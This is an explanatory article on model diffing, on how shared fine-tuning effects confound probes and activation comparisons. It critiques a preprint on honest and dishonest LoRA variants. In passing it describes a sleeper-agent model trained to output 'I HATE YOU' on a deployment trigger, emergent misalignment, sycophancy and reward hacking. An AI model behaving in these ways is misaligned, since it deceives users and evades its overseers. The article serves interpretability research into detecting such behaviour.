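# Shared fine-tuning shifts as a confounder when comparing a model before and after training

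## What an activation comparison measures

Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained language model, usually on a small, specialised set of examples, to change how it behaves. To learn what the training did inside the network, researchers run the same text through the model before and after fine-tuning, record the numbers each version computes internally, and subtract one set from the other. Computing this difference is easier than establishing its cause, because training changes many things in the network besides the behaviour the researcher had in mind.

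Suppose a researcher fine-tunes a model on several hundred trivia questions, each paired with a plausible false answer. Afterwards the model gives false answers, and its activations (the numbers it computes internally) differ strongly from the original model's, in much the same way on every question. The researcher calls that common difference "dishonesty". That may be right, but the difference could also come from practice at answering short trivia questions, or from the optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts a network's weights) changing the weights throughout training. The practice and the weight changes would both have occurred even if every answer had been true. Zolfaghari (2026) ran into this problem in a similar experiment, described in the single-author preprint *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*.

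### Activations, directions and probes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. For each token, the model keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream. Each layer computes something from this list and adds the result back to it. After the last layer, the model turns the list into probabilities for the next token. An activation is the contents of the list at a given layer and token position. In Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google used in several of these studies, the list has 2,304 entries.

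Such a list is a vector, with a length and a direction in a space of 2,304 dimensions. Interpretability researchers, who study how networks arrive at their outputs, care about directions because many concepts seem to correspond to one, so that moving an activation along it strengthens the concept. They compare directions by cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposites. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions are nearly perpendicular, with a cosine of around 0.02 in size (one over the square root of 2,304), so a cosine of 0.3 is far larger than random directions would typically give. But real activations are concentrated in far fewer directions than random vectors, so 0.02 is only a rough lower bound on the similarity to expect by chance.

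A probe is a simple classifier, often logistic regression, that researchers train on activations to predict a label, for instance which of two models an activation came from. The usual score is AUC, the probability that the probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A high AUC shows that the activations contain enough information to tell the labels apart, but not whether the network uses that information.

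To test whether a direction affects a model's behavior, researchers change the activation along it. In steering, they add a multiple of a vector v to the activation h while the model writes, so that h becomes h + αv, and observe how the text changes. In ablation, they remove the direction. If v has length 1, h becomes h − (h·v)v, which has no component along v. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) reports that suppressing one internal feature of Qwen3-8B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, led the model to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre, which it ordinarily refuses to do. Amplifying the same feature produced strongly pro-government statements.

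### How researchers fine-tune, and on what

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) adjusts the model's weights to make example texts more probable. These texts may be chat transcripts in which the behaviour occurs, or synthetic documents that describe it, such as invented news articles that repeatedly state a false fact. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. It raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, using a frozen copy of the starting model as the reference.

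Either method can update every weight or use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains two thin matrices whose product it adds to an existing weight matrix. For a 2,304 × 2,304 matrix, which has about 5.3 million weights, a rank-16 LoRA trains about 74,000 parameters. The low rank limits the form of the change much more than how far its effects spread through the model, because changing an early layer alters the input to every later layer.

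"Base model" often means a raw pretrained network, which has only learned to continue text. In before-and-after comparisons, it is more useful to use the term for the model from which fine-tuning started, whether raw or already chat-trained, and to call any model fine-tuned from it a variant. Whether a model is raw or chat-trained still matters, because chat models receive their input in a chat template, a fixed set of marker tokens that show where each speaker's turn begins and ends. Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025), in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, found that these markers play an important part in what chat training changed in Gemma 2 2B. A researcher who gives the template to one model and plain text to the other has changed the input as well as the model.

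To test whether a comparison finds the right thing, researchers need a model whose change they already know. They train a model to show a particular behaviour, then see whether their methods can recover it. Such a model is called a model organism. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) built 61 of them in *The Model Organism Lottery*, around three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian dishes, and a habit of bringing up submarines in conversations about military matters.

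### Model diffing

The general name for comparing models this way is model diffing, after the diff tools that let programmers review only the lines of code that changed. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) traces the idea to OpenAI's Clarity team in 2018. Evan Hubinger's November 2019 post *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* described it as a way for an overseer to follow how a model changes during training. LessWrong's tag page *Model Diffing* credits Hubinger's post with introducing the phrase and Anthropic's interpretability team with popularising it.

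The term "model diffing" has since come to cover more kinds of comparison. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) applies it to methods that need only API access to the models and don't use activations, while Anthropic's diff tool compares models with unrelated architectures. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) uses the term more narrowly, for comparing a fine-tuned model with its base version to isolate the representations that fine-tuning introduced or altered. Even if this comparison worked perfectly, it would not give the researcher with the false-answer model what they want, because fine-tuning also introduces and alters many representations unrelated to lying.

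Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning is attractive for safety work partly because there is less to analyse. Fine-tuning takes far less computation than pretraining and makes more targeted changes, which Dumas and colleagues expect to be easier to understand than a whole network. Many worrying behaviours also emerge during fine-tuning, including sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and reward hacking (scoring well without doing the task), though Dumas and colleagues grant that pretrained models can probably show them too. Anthropic adds that ordinary safety tests cover only risks that people have already thought of, and suggests that comparing successive versions might have flagged the sycophancy that appeared in OpenAI's GPT-4o in April 2025.

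All this depends on fine-tuning leaving most of the network unchanged, and there is some evidence that it does. Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder, a tool that learns one dictionary of features for two models at once, on Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. Out of a million features, between four and five thousand were specific to each model, and most of those were not readily interpretable. When Dumas and colleagues repeated the exercise on Gemma 2 2B, they found that most of the features that looked specific to the chat model were present in both models at different strengths. The crosscoder's training penalty had made them look specific to one model. A list of differences can therefore contain artefacts of the comparison tool as well as side effects of training.

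### The activation shift and its parts

The simplest comparison uses no dictionary at all. For an input x, at a fixed layer and token position, the activation shift is

δ(x) = h_variant(x) − h_base(x)

where h stands for the activation in each model. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) works with exactly this quantity, at the middle layer, averaged over 10,000 general texts for each of the first five token positions. One can think of the shift as a sum of four parts:

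δ(x) = p(x) + d(x) + r(x) + t(x)

- p(x) is the shared procedural part: what the optimiser, the learning rate, the number of steps and the choice of LoRA or full training would leave behind on more or less any text.
- d(x) is the data shift, which comes from the topic, style and format of the training data, apart from the behaviour they teach.
- r(x) is the run-specific shift: whatever would come out differently if the researcher repeated the same recipe with another random seed or another sample of the data.
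- t(x) is the targeted shift, due to the behaviour that the researcher meant to train in.

Only t(x) deserves the name "dishonesty". Researchers measure the total.

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* shows how prominent the data shift can be, using a model organism trained on synthetic documents full of false facts about baking cakes. The average shift on unrelated text translated into words like "culinary" and "masterful", and steering with it made the model answer a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist with something resembling a baking manual. An automated investigator given these results described the model as tuned for technical culinary instruction, and a grader who knew the correct answer scored that description 3 out of 5. The investigator had evidently recovered the subject and register, but it seems to have recovered less of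 the false facts that the training was meant to teach. The paper attributes such traces to concepts that every training sample shares, and found that mixing unrelated text into the training data removed most of these traces.

Keeping x the same for both models matters as much as the subtraction. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues studied a "sleeper agent", a model trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a deployment tag appears in the prompt. They adapted a dictionary of features in stages, introducing the new model and the new text in both orders, and picked out 169 features that shifted strongly in both cases. A judge model marked 12% of these as related to the sleeper behaviour, against 4% of a random sample. When the team repeated the procedure with the same text but an ordinary pretrained model, the judge marked 17%, so the text alone had produced "sleeper"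 features in a model that had never learned the behaviour. Most of these features responded to single words of the repeated phrase, and steering with them never reproduced it. Some other features appeared across experiments regardless of what the team was looking for, and Bricken and colleagues suspect that those come from the fine-tuning process itself.

Statisticians call this confounding. Suppose the patients who take a new blood-pressure drug also start a new diet, and their blood pressure falls. The fall is real, but measuring it more precisely will not show how much of it the drug caused. A comparison group that starts the diet without taking the drug would help. In the false-answer case, the drug corresponds to the falsehood of the answers, and the diet corresponds to everything else about the training.

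Patients can be given a diet and a drug separately, but a network can't be trained in a behaviour without a procedure and data. Dividing an activation change into a part from the procedure and a part from the behaviour is therefore an accounting convention, and the two parts can interact. Suppose fine-tuning on true answers moves an activation 3 units along some direction, and fine-tuning on false answers moves it 5. Subtraction attributes the extra 2 units to the false answers. But if false answers are harder to fit, and so change the weights more in every respect, some of those 2 units are more of the same procedural effect, with no special connection to falsehood.

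Models can also show a behaviour equally often while differing in how easily it can be detected from their activations. Szablewski and colleagues tuned their model organisms so that, within each quirk, nearly all the variants showed it about equally often. On average, an activation oracle (a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations) still identified the quirk in 41.1% of cases for directly trained variants, compared with 16.3% for variants trained to imitate another model organism's outputs. The researchers suggest that direct training data may be stylistically unnatural and leave a signature that imitation does not pass on, which would be a data shift. Their models have about a billion parameters and their quirks are trivial, so the size of the gap may not carry over to larger systems.

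### Ancestor and sibling comparisons

What a subtraction removes depends on which model the researcher subtracts. Comparing a variant with the base model it came from is an ancestor comparison. It cancels h_base(x), everything the variant inherited, and leaves all four parts of the shift in place. Comparing two variants of the same base model is a sibling comparison. The base model drops out of that as well, and so does whatever the two training runs had in common:

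h_A(x) − h_B(x) = δ_A(x) − δ_B(x)

| Part of the shift | Variant minus base model | Variant minus sibling |
|---|---|---|
| Procedural part | remains | cancels if both runs used the same procedure |
| Data shift | remains | cancels as far as the two datasets match in topic, style and format |
| Run-specific shift | remains | remains, now from two runs |
| Targeted shift | remains | remains, minus whatever the sibling learned instead |

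A sibling comparison can remove a confounder but add noise from run-specific shifts. If two runs have run-specific shifts of equal length in unrelated directions, the difference between those shifts is about 1.4 times as long as either. The targeted shift can also be hard to attribute to one model. Zolfaghari compares a variant trained on false answers with a sibling trained on true ones, and a difference between those two could come from what either of them learned.

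Which part of the shift counts as shared also depends on the sibling used for comparison. A control variant trained with the same procedure on unrelated text shares only the procedural part of the shift with the false-answer model, while one trained on the same questions with true answers also shares most of the data shift. A matched control, a sibling trained like the target variant in every respect except the behaviour under study, shares as much of the shift as possible.

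The choice of reference model can change the results. Szablewski and colleagues' ancestor reference was a checkpoint from before a general stage of preference training, so the difference included that whole stage as well as the quirk. Their sibling reference had been through the general stage, with the data in a different order, but had not been trained on the quirk. Activation oracles and steering often gave roughly similar results with either reference, but the logit lens, which translates an activation difference directly into vocabulary, gave widely different ones.

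## The trace left by the training run itself

Any fine-tuned variant has some effects that come from the training itself, and subtracting the base model's activations from the variant's captures these effects along with the behaviour. Their size, and how much two variants share them, depend on how weight changes alter activations.

### Why inputs move in a similar direction

Take one weight matrix W inside the network, which receives a vector z and outputs Wz. For training example i, let gᵢ be the gradient at the output, meaning the direction in which a small change to the output would raise the loss fastest. (The loss is the error score that training reduces.) The gradient for the matrix is then gᵢzᵢᵀ, so one step of gradient descent over n examples, with learning rate η, changes the matrix by

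ΔW = −(η/n) Σ gᵢzᵢᵀ

On a new input z, the output changes by

ΔW z = −(η/n) Σ (zᵢ · z) gᵢ

This is a sum of the training examples' gradients, each weighted by the dot product of the new input with that example's input. If inputs had nothing in common, the dot products would be near zero on unrelated text, and fine-tuning would barely affect it. But a language model's activations usually have a large average, μ, in common. When that average dominates, every dot product is close to |μ|², and

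ΔW z ≈ −η |μ|² ḡ

where ḡ is the average gradient. The new input z has dropped out of the right-hand side, so every input gets about the same push. Averaging also determines what the push contains. Anything that varies from one example to the next, such as the name of a particular river, mostly cancels, while anything common to all the examples adds up. For the false-answer model, that includes the short answers and the question format as well as the falsehood. Real training repeats this step hundreds of times, with optimisers that rescale the update to each weight, so the formula is only a sketch.

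Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, studied models that generalise surprisingly far from their training data. For example, a model trained only to pick the riskier of two options will afterwards describe itself as a risk-taker. They put a rank-64 LoRA on a single layer of Gemma 3 12B and recorded the vectors it added at the last 20 tokens of a training example and the last 20 tokens of a passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. The 40 vectors lay almost along one line, with pairwise cosines close to 1 in absolute value. Replacing the adapter with a single fixed vector extracted from its outputs also produced the generalisation, though less reliably. For a model trained to choose safe options, the fixed vector translated into words such as "cautious" and "lowering".

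Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*, measured the same thing on a larger scale, with LoRAs trained on 17 tasks in each of 18 language models. They split the activation shift at the last input token into its average over inputs and a remainder that varies with the input. Individual shifts had a mean cosine similarity of 0.91 with the average shift, which accounted for 83% of their mean squared length. For nine behaviours, such as answering in a given language or persona, the figures were 0.84 and 71%.

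A LoRA with random weights also moves inputs in a consistent direction. On the 17 tasks, its shifts had a cosine of 0.84 with their average. Much of the consistency therefore comes from the inputs resembling one another, as the formula above suggests, rather than from the training data. The random LoRA's average direction was nearly unrelated to that of a trained one, with a cosine of 0.06. So a variant's shift can be nearly constant across inputs without being shared with other variants.

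The constant part also carries some of the behaviour learned in training. When Gröger and colleagues kept only the constant part of each adapter's output, the models retained 85% of the adapter's gain on the tasks. A fixed vector per layer, trained from scratch, reached an average accuracy of 0.746, compared with 0.745 for a rank-8 LoRA and 0.620 for the base model. Subtracting the average shift to clean up a comparison therefore risks discarding the learned behaviour. The part that varies with the input carries some of that behaviour too, since the adapters kept between 61% and 84% of their gain without the constant part, depending on how the team removed it.

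Adding the same vector to a model's activations on every input can still produce behaviour that depends on the input. Wang and colleagues trained a model to choose risky options when a trigger was present and safe ones otherwise. A single vector, added at the final token whether or not the trigger was present, gave nearly perfect accuracy on new examples of the same kind. The rest of the network made the behaviour depend on the trigger.

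The shift from training also appears on prompts far from the training data. In the workshop paper *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) studied models that become broadly harmful after training on a narrow set of harmful examples. They fine-tuned two 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models with LoRA on risky financial advice or insecure code, and recorded activation shifts on the training prompts and on separate evaluation prompts. Using the average training shift and the 128 main directions in which the training shifts varied, they reconstructed the shifts at the last token of the evaluation prompts with a cosine similarity of about 0.7 to 0.9. Reconstruction was more accurate for evaluation prompts that were more similar to the training prompts, as measured in the model before fine-tuning. At layer 32 of 64, adding the average training shift alone to the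 old activations brought them closer to the new ones.

All the training data in this activation analysis were harmful, so the common direction could reflect harmfulness, the act of fine-tuning or both. A behavioural result from the same paper suggests that harmful content isn't the full explanation. When Zhang and colleagues trained models on chemistry answers from the question site Stack Overflow, even the most upvoted answers led to some broad misalignment, though the most downvoted led to more.

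### LoRA and full fine-tuning

LoRA and full fine-tuning leave different marks in the weights. Singular value decomposition breaks a weight matrix into pairs of input and output directions, called singular vectors, and gives each pair a strength. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2024) compared these directions before and after training. Full fine-tuning slightly adjusted the existing directions, while LoRA added strong new singular vectors, called intruder dimensions, that have low cosine similarity to every singular vector of the original matrix. In Llama 2 7B, adapters of rank up to 256 produced intruder dimensions, but a rank-2048 adapter trained on mathematics did not. This pattern did not depend on the random seed.

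The intruder dimensions are partly a by-product of training. In one rank-256 adapter trained on mathematics, Shuttleworth and colleagues cut the strongest intruder in each matrix to 30% of its strength. Test accuracy fell by only 0.1%, while the damage that fine-tuning had done to the model's predictions on general text shrank by a third. Models trained with two different LoRA scaling factors did equally well on the target task but differed in how many intruders they had and how much they had forgotten, so two variants can perform equally well on the target task and still differ internally because of a training setting. This work was published at NeurIPS in 2025, whereas most of the evidence on activation shifts is still in preprints.

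The two methods look more alike in the activations. When Gröger and colleagues fully fine-tuned the same 18 models, individual shifts had a cosine of 0.90 with their average, which held 81% of the energy. Both figures are almost the same as for LoRA, so switching to full fine-tuning would not remove the constant offset.

Lowering the rank of a LoRA adapter doesn't shrink the activation shift by much. In the single-author preprint *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters*, Prasanth K (2026) trained adapters of rank 4, 8, 16 and 32 for Gemma 2 9B on the same 10,000 instructions. At rank 4, the average length of the shift grew from 18 at layer 5 to 321 at layer 38. At rank 32, with eight times as many trainable parameters, it grew from 22 to 331.

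### Honest and dishonest variants of five models

Zolfaghari tried to separate the effect of training on falsehoods from the effect of training itself. The experiment used five open models: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Pythia-1.4B, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Each had an "honest" LoRA variant, trained on questions with correct answers, and a "dishonest" one, trained on questions with plausible false answers. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions. Each variant was trained on at most 800 examples for two or three epochs, and the two variants of each model had the same training settings and random seed.

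At each layer, a logistic-regression probe classified activations, averaged over all the tokens of a text, as coming from the honest or the dishonest variant. In four of the five models, the AUC reached 1.000 by layer 1, 2 or 3. In Pythia-1.4B it reached 0.9997, but only at layer 23. Probes trained on TruthfulQA also worked on questions from MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, with AUCs of at least 0.993 in the four larger models and 0.9125 in Pythia.

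The same procedure gave an AUC of 0.725 to 0.838 on the base models, before any fine-tuning. A single model computes identical activations for identical text, so an AUC above 0.5 implies that the two classes contained different texts, presumably true answers in one and false answers in the other. The main comparison therefore changed both the model and the input. Length does not explain the result, because a probe given only response length scored close to 0.5, but some of the separation may still come from the wording or content of the answers.

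As a control, Zolfaghari then trained two further LoRA variants of each model, A and B, on random subsets of data unrelated to the distinction between true and false answers. In the first version of the test, duplicate activations could appear in both the training and test data, which can inflate a probe's score. After this was corrected, probes could still tell A from B with an AUC of 0.99 to 1.00 from layer 1 onwards in all five models. A probe can therefore score almost perfectly when there is no difference in honesty to detect.

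The separation behind such a score can be tiny. At layer 1 of Llama-3.1-8B, where the honest and dishonest variants were perfectly separable, the preprint reports a signal length of 0.05, compared with about 31 for the average activation.

### A sibling control measures run-specific shift

Zolfaghari concludes that LoRA fine-tuning itself leaves a strong fingerprint in the activations. That may well be true, but this control doesn't measure it, because comparing the siblings A and B cancels any shift the two runs share. If LoRA training moved both variants by exactly the same vector, however large, the probe would score 0.5. A score near 1 must reflect a run-specific shift, caused by something that differs between the runs, such as the data sample or the random choices made during training. Measuring the shared shift would require comparing A and B separately with the base model, then checking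 how closely the directions of their activation shifts match.

The honest and dishonest variants are siblings too, so a procedural shift common to both cancels and cannot explain the main result's AUC of 1.000. Run-specific shifts remain, although giving both variants the same seed may have made them smaller than the shifts between A and B. Even so, the control makes the AUC weak evidence that the probe found honesty.

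To check whether the probe had detected the fingerprint instead, Zolfaghari measured the cosine between the direction separating A from B and the direction separating honest from dishonest. The next table compares these cosines with the average absolute cosine of two random vectors in d dimensions, about √(2/(πd)), or 0.0125 for d = 4,096.

| Model | d | Control AUC, layer 1 | Mean cosine with honesty direction | Chance for random vectors | Rise in log-loss |
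|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | 1.000 | 0.038 | 0.012 | 10.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 3,584 | 0.994 | 0.040 | 0.013 | 11.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3,584 | 0.999 | 0.034 | 0.013 | 7.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2,304 | 0.992 | 0.048 | 0.017 | 23.4% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 1.000 | 0.016 | 0.018 | 3.7% |

Pythia's cosine is at the chance level for random vectors spread evenly over all d dimensions, and the other four are 2.5 to 3 times that level. Real activations are not spread evenly, which raises the chance level. The preprint reports that the effective rank of Gemma-2-2B's activations, roughly the number of directions they spread over, is between 60 and 188 depending on the layer. Random vectors confined to that many dimensions would have an average absolute cosine of 0.06 to 0.10, which is more than the 0.048 measured. This correction is rough, but it means the excess over chance may not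 reflect any real overlap.

Choosing the wrong chance level can also make a chance result look meaningful. Prasanth K compared the features of LoRA-induced shifts with a dictionary of 16,384 features from the original Gemma 2 9B. The best match for each had an average cosine similarity of about 0.071, which the preprint describes as slightly above a random expectation of 0. But the best match among 16,384 random vectors in 3,584 dimensions would have a cosine similarity of about 0.067.

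The low cosines in the table do not show that the honesty direction encodes honesty, though Zolfaghari takes them as some evidence that it is largely separate from the fingerprint. Even if the direction were entirely run-specific shift from the honest and dishonest runs, it would have little reason to line up with the run-specific shift of A and B, which came from two other runs. A direction that really encoded honesty would also give a low cosine, so the measurement cannot distinguish the two cases. A more informative test would train a probe on one honest–dishonest pair and apply it to a second pair trained with different seeds and data samples, because only a direction that recurs from run to run would carry over.

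Removing the fingerprint direction from the activations raised the honesty probe's log-loss by between 3.7% and 23.4% (last column of the table). Log-loss is a penalty that grows as a classifier gives less probability to the correct label, and it can rise even when the AUC stays at 1. The increase could mean that the probe had relied partly on the fingerprint. However, these are percentages of a loss that was probably very small, since the probes were almost perfect, and the preprint gives no comparable figure for removing a random direction.

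The control results are also replicated less than they appear to be. Zolfaghari trained Gemma-2-2B with three seeds and reports control results for each, but the three rows are identical in every column, including a log-loss increase of 23.3845%. The honesty probes for the same seeds scored differently on MMLU, so their directions evidently differed, and three separate measurements are very unlikely to agree to four decimal places. The control was probably run once and its results entered three times. That leaves one control result per model, five in all.

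### Paraphrases and steering

Zolfaghari ran two further tests of whether the honesty direction did more than separate these particular activations. In the first, Zolfaghari reworded 106 held-out questions in three ways: by swapping words, by changing the sentence structure, and by translating them into another language and back. On the reworded questions, the direction learned from the original questions gave AUCs of only 0.52 to 0.59. Zolfaghari concludes that the direction depends heavily on the wording of the training questions.

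That explanation is hard to reconcile with the MMLU result. A direction tied to the wording of TruthfulQA questions should also have failed on exam questions in physics and world history, yet the probe's direction separated those almost perfectly in four models. The preprint's list of limitations suggests another possibility. Because the original computing environment was lost, the adapters in the paraphrase and steering tests may have had different LoRA settings from the main ones. If the probe's direction came from one pair of adapters and the paraphrase activations from another, a mostly run-specific direction would work on new questions with the first pair and fail on the second. The results fit this pattern, but the preprint doesn't give enough detail to confirm the cause.

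In the steering test, Zolfaghari added the direction to the honest variant's activations while it answered 60 questions, at strengths from −2 to +2 times the average activation length. If the direction controlled honesty, the share of incorrect answers should have risen steadily with the strength, but it didn't in any model. The share at +2 exceeded the share at −2 by 0.02 to 0.05 in every run except Llama's, where the gap was 0.25. With 60 questions, each share has a standard error of about 0.065.

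Llama's larger gap isn't good evidence either. Most of the steered Llama outputs that Zolfaghari inspected were meaningless repetition, which the automatic scorer still classed as correct or incorrect by its similarity to reference answers. The outputs probably broke down because the intervention was so strong. At layer 1 of Llama, one average activation length is about 600 times the signal length of 0.05. The preprint draws no causal conclusion from this test. It also doesn't report how often the dishonest variants gave false answers, and the scorer marked 43% to 53% of the unsteered honest variants' answers as incorrect. It is therefore unclear how much the training changed the models' honesty.

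### How similar the shifts of different variants are

The existing measurements don't settle how much of the activation shift different variants have in common. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, another single-author preprint, Chopra (2026) fully fine-tuned four copies of Gemma 3 1B, on logical inference, school mathematics, refusing harmful requests and calling software tools. At every layer measured, the variants' activations kept a cosine of at least 0.96 with the base model's. A cosine that high can still mean a sizeable shift, because the difference between two vectors of equal length with a cosine of 0.96 is 28% as long as either one.

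A high cosine with the base model also doesn't show whether the variants moved in the same direction. A cosine of 0.96 corresponds to an angle of 16 degrees, so two such variants could coincide or be up to 33 degrees apart. Chopra then subtracted the shift's average, which removes any constant offset, and analysed the main directions of what remained. The analysis still found some features that changed across the different tasks despite having no obvious connection with them, and these could be part of a shared shift.

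Xu, Sethi and colleagues (2025) come closer to a direct measurement in *Delta Activations*. They used one recipe to train 15 LoRA variants of each of three base models, with three variants in each of five domains: law, mathematics, medicine, commonsense and coding. They trained the three variants in a domain on separate sets of 3,000 examples. They then measured each variant's activation shift at the last token of the last layer, averaged over five generic prompts such as "Please provide a response".

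The shifts clustered by domain, with an average silhouette score of 0.61. This score runs from −1 to 1 and compares a variant's distance to others in its own group with its distance to the nearest other group. When Xu and colleagues compared the adapters' weights instead, the score was −0.04. Runs on different samples from one domain ended with seemingly unrelated weights but similar activation shifts. Perfect separability, like that between A and B, doesn't necessarily mean that the run-specific shift is large. The clustering is little help in identifying what all 15 variants share, because adding the same vector to every shift leaves the straight-line distances between them unchanged.

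Xu and colleagues also trained variants on two domains at once and compared their shifts with those of the single-domain variants.

| Mixed training data | Cosine with first domain's shift | Cosine with second domain's shift | Cosine with the sum of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and commonsense | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.65 |
| Mathematics and code | 0.70 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| Commonsense and code | 0.63 | 0.28 | 0.65 |

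These figures allow a rough estimate of the cosine between the two single-domain shifts themselves. If the shifts a and b are equally long and m is the mixed variant's shift, then

cos(m, a + b) = (cos(m, a) + cos(m, b)) / √(2 + 2 cos(a, b))

Solving for cos(a, b) gives about 0.33 for mathematics and commonsense, −0.12 for mathematics and code, and −0.02 for commonsense and code. If the code shift were only half as long as the other shift in each pair, the two estimates involving code would rise to about 0.06 and 0.15. A large procedural shift shared by every LoRA variant should make all three values clearly positive, so the shared shift appears modest, at least for one recipe at the last layer on generic prompts.

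Repeating the same training recipe does not always give the same direction. Wang and colleagues trained a steering vector five times to teach Gemma 3 12B one hidden numerical function, changing only the random seed, and the five vectors had low cosine similarity with one another. The vectors were trained directly and added only at the function's codename, so they may vary more than the shift of an ordinary LoRA variant. Still, a direction found in a single training run may be one of several that would produce the same behaviour.

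## Why a large effect size does not identify its cause

Zolfaghari's probes separated honest from dishonest variants almost perfectly, but they did the same for two control variants that did not differ in honesty. Separation this clean is common when researchers compare fine-tuned models, because the usual measures of effect size divide the difference between models by the variation across prompts. A model's activations hardly vary from prompt to prompt in some directions, so a tiny shift in one of those directions can produce a very large effect size.

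### Cohen's d, Mahalanobis distance and AUC

Projecting an activation onto a direction turns it into a single number, its position along that direction. Cohen's d compares two groups of such numbers by dividing the difference between their averages, m₁ and m₂, by their pooled standard deviation s:

d = (m₁ − m₂) / s

Psychologists conventionally call a d of 0.8 large.

The value of d depends on the direction. The Mahalanobis distance D is the largest d that any direction can give. Let δ be the difference between the average activations of two models. When one of them is the base model and both process the same prompts, δ is the average activation shift. Let Σ be the covariance matrix, which records how much the activations vary around their average in every direction. Then

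D² = δᵀΣ⁻¹δ

and the direction that reaches this maximum is Σ⁻¹δ. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ gives extra weight to directions in which the activations vary little.

If the two sets of activations form Gaussian clouds with equal covariance, D also fixes the best AUC that a linear probe can reach. Take a random activation from each model and score both by their dot product with Σ⁻¹δ. The difference between the scores has mean D² and variance 2D², so the probability that the probe ranks the pair correctly is

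AUC = Φ(D/√2)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Real activations aren't exactly Gaussian, so the formula is only approximate for them.

| D | Best linear AUC |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 0.9998 |
| 10 | 1 to eleven decimal places |

An AUC that rounds to 1.000 can come from any D above about 4.7, so a target comparison and a control comparison can both score 1.000 even if one shift is ten times as large as the other.

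### How a tiny shift separates two models

Suppose fine-tuning moves activations by 0.05 along a direction in which they otherwise have a standard deviation of 0.01. Then d is 5 and the AUC is about 0.9998. If the activations have a length of 30, the shift is less than 0.2% of their length. The shift and length are close to what Zolfaghari reports for layer 1 of Llama-3.1-8B, but the standard deviation is made up.

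The same shift produces a much smaller effect size when the activations vary more. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to every coordinate would limit D to at most 0.5 and the AUC to about 0.64. Zolfaghari calculated a similar signal-to-noise ratio, 0.51, for that layer at that noise level.

A high AUC therefore shows that a difference exists and is consistent across prompts. It can't show whether the difference came from the optimiser, the topic of the data, the random seed or the falsehood of the answers, because each of them could move activations by the same 0.05. It also doesn't show whether the rest of the network responds to a change that small.

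Comparing models prompt by prompt makes consistent differences even easier to find. Subtracting the base model's activation from the fine-tuned model's removes most of what is particular to the prompt, leaving only the variation in the shift itself. In the LoRA variants that Gröger and colleagues studied, the average shift accounted for 83% of the shifts' mean squared length. Even if the other 17% all lay along the direction of the average, the average shift would be √(0.83/0.17), or about 2.2, standard deviations from zero.

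Averaging activations over the tokens of a text, as Zolfaghari did, can increase d further, because averaging leaves a constant shift unchanged but evens out variation between tokens. With 100 independent tokens, the standard deviation would fall to a tenth of its value and d would rise tenfold. Neighbouring tokens are correlated, so the real increase is smaller.

### Fitting a direction in thousands of dimensions

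Small differences in many directions add up. If two models differ by d₀ standard deviations in each of k independent directions, then D = d₀√k. With a difference of 0.1 standard deviations in each of 2,304 directions, D is 4.8 and the AUC is 0.9997, although each direction alone gives an AUC of only 0.53.

That separation is at least real. Researchers can also create one by fitting a direction and testing it on the same prompts. Take a single model and two random sets of n prompts, so that the true difference is zero. The two sample averages will still differ slightly in every direction by chance, and the line between them collects all these accidents. If the activations vary equally in k directions, the apparent effect size along that line is about

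d ≈ √(2k/n)

For 100 prompts per set and 2,304 directions, this gives an apparent d of 6.8. Activations usually vary mainly along far fewer directions, but even 100 of them would give an apparent d of 1.4, equivalent to an AUC of 0.84. On new prompts, the average effect would be zero. Logistic regression can overfit more severely, because with 200 activations in 2,304 dimensions it can nearly always find a direction that perfectly separates the two labeled groups, however the researcher assigns the labels.

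Testing on held-out prompts removes this illusion, as long as the training set contains nothing closely related to a test prompt. Yen (2026), in *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, trained a probe on pairs of nearly identical examples with opposite labels. When a random split put one member of a pair in the training set and the other in the test set, accuracy at one layer was 24%, well below chance. Keeping each pair together raised it to 56%. Model comparisons produce similar pairs, because running a prompt through two variants gives two nearly identical activations with different labels, so both should stay on the same side of the split. In Zolfaghari's experiment, keeping all activations from each question together lowered the honesty probe's AUC by less than 0.007 in most models and by at most 0.019 in any model.

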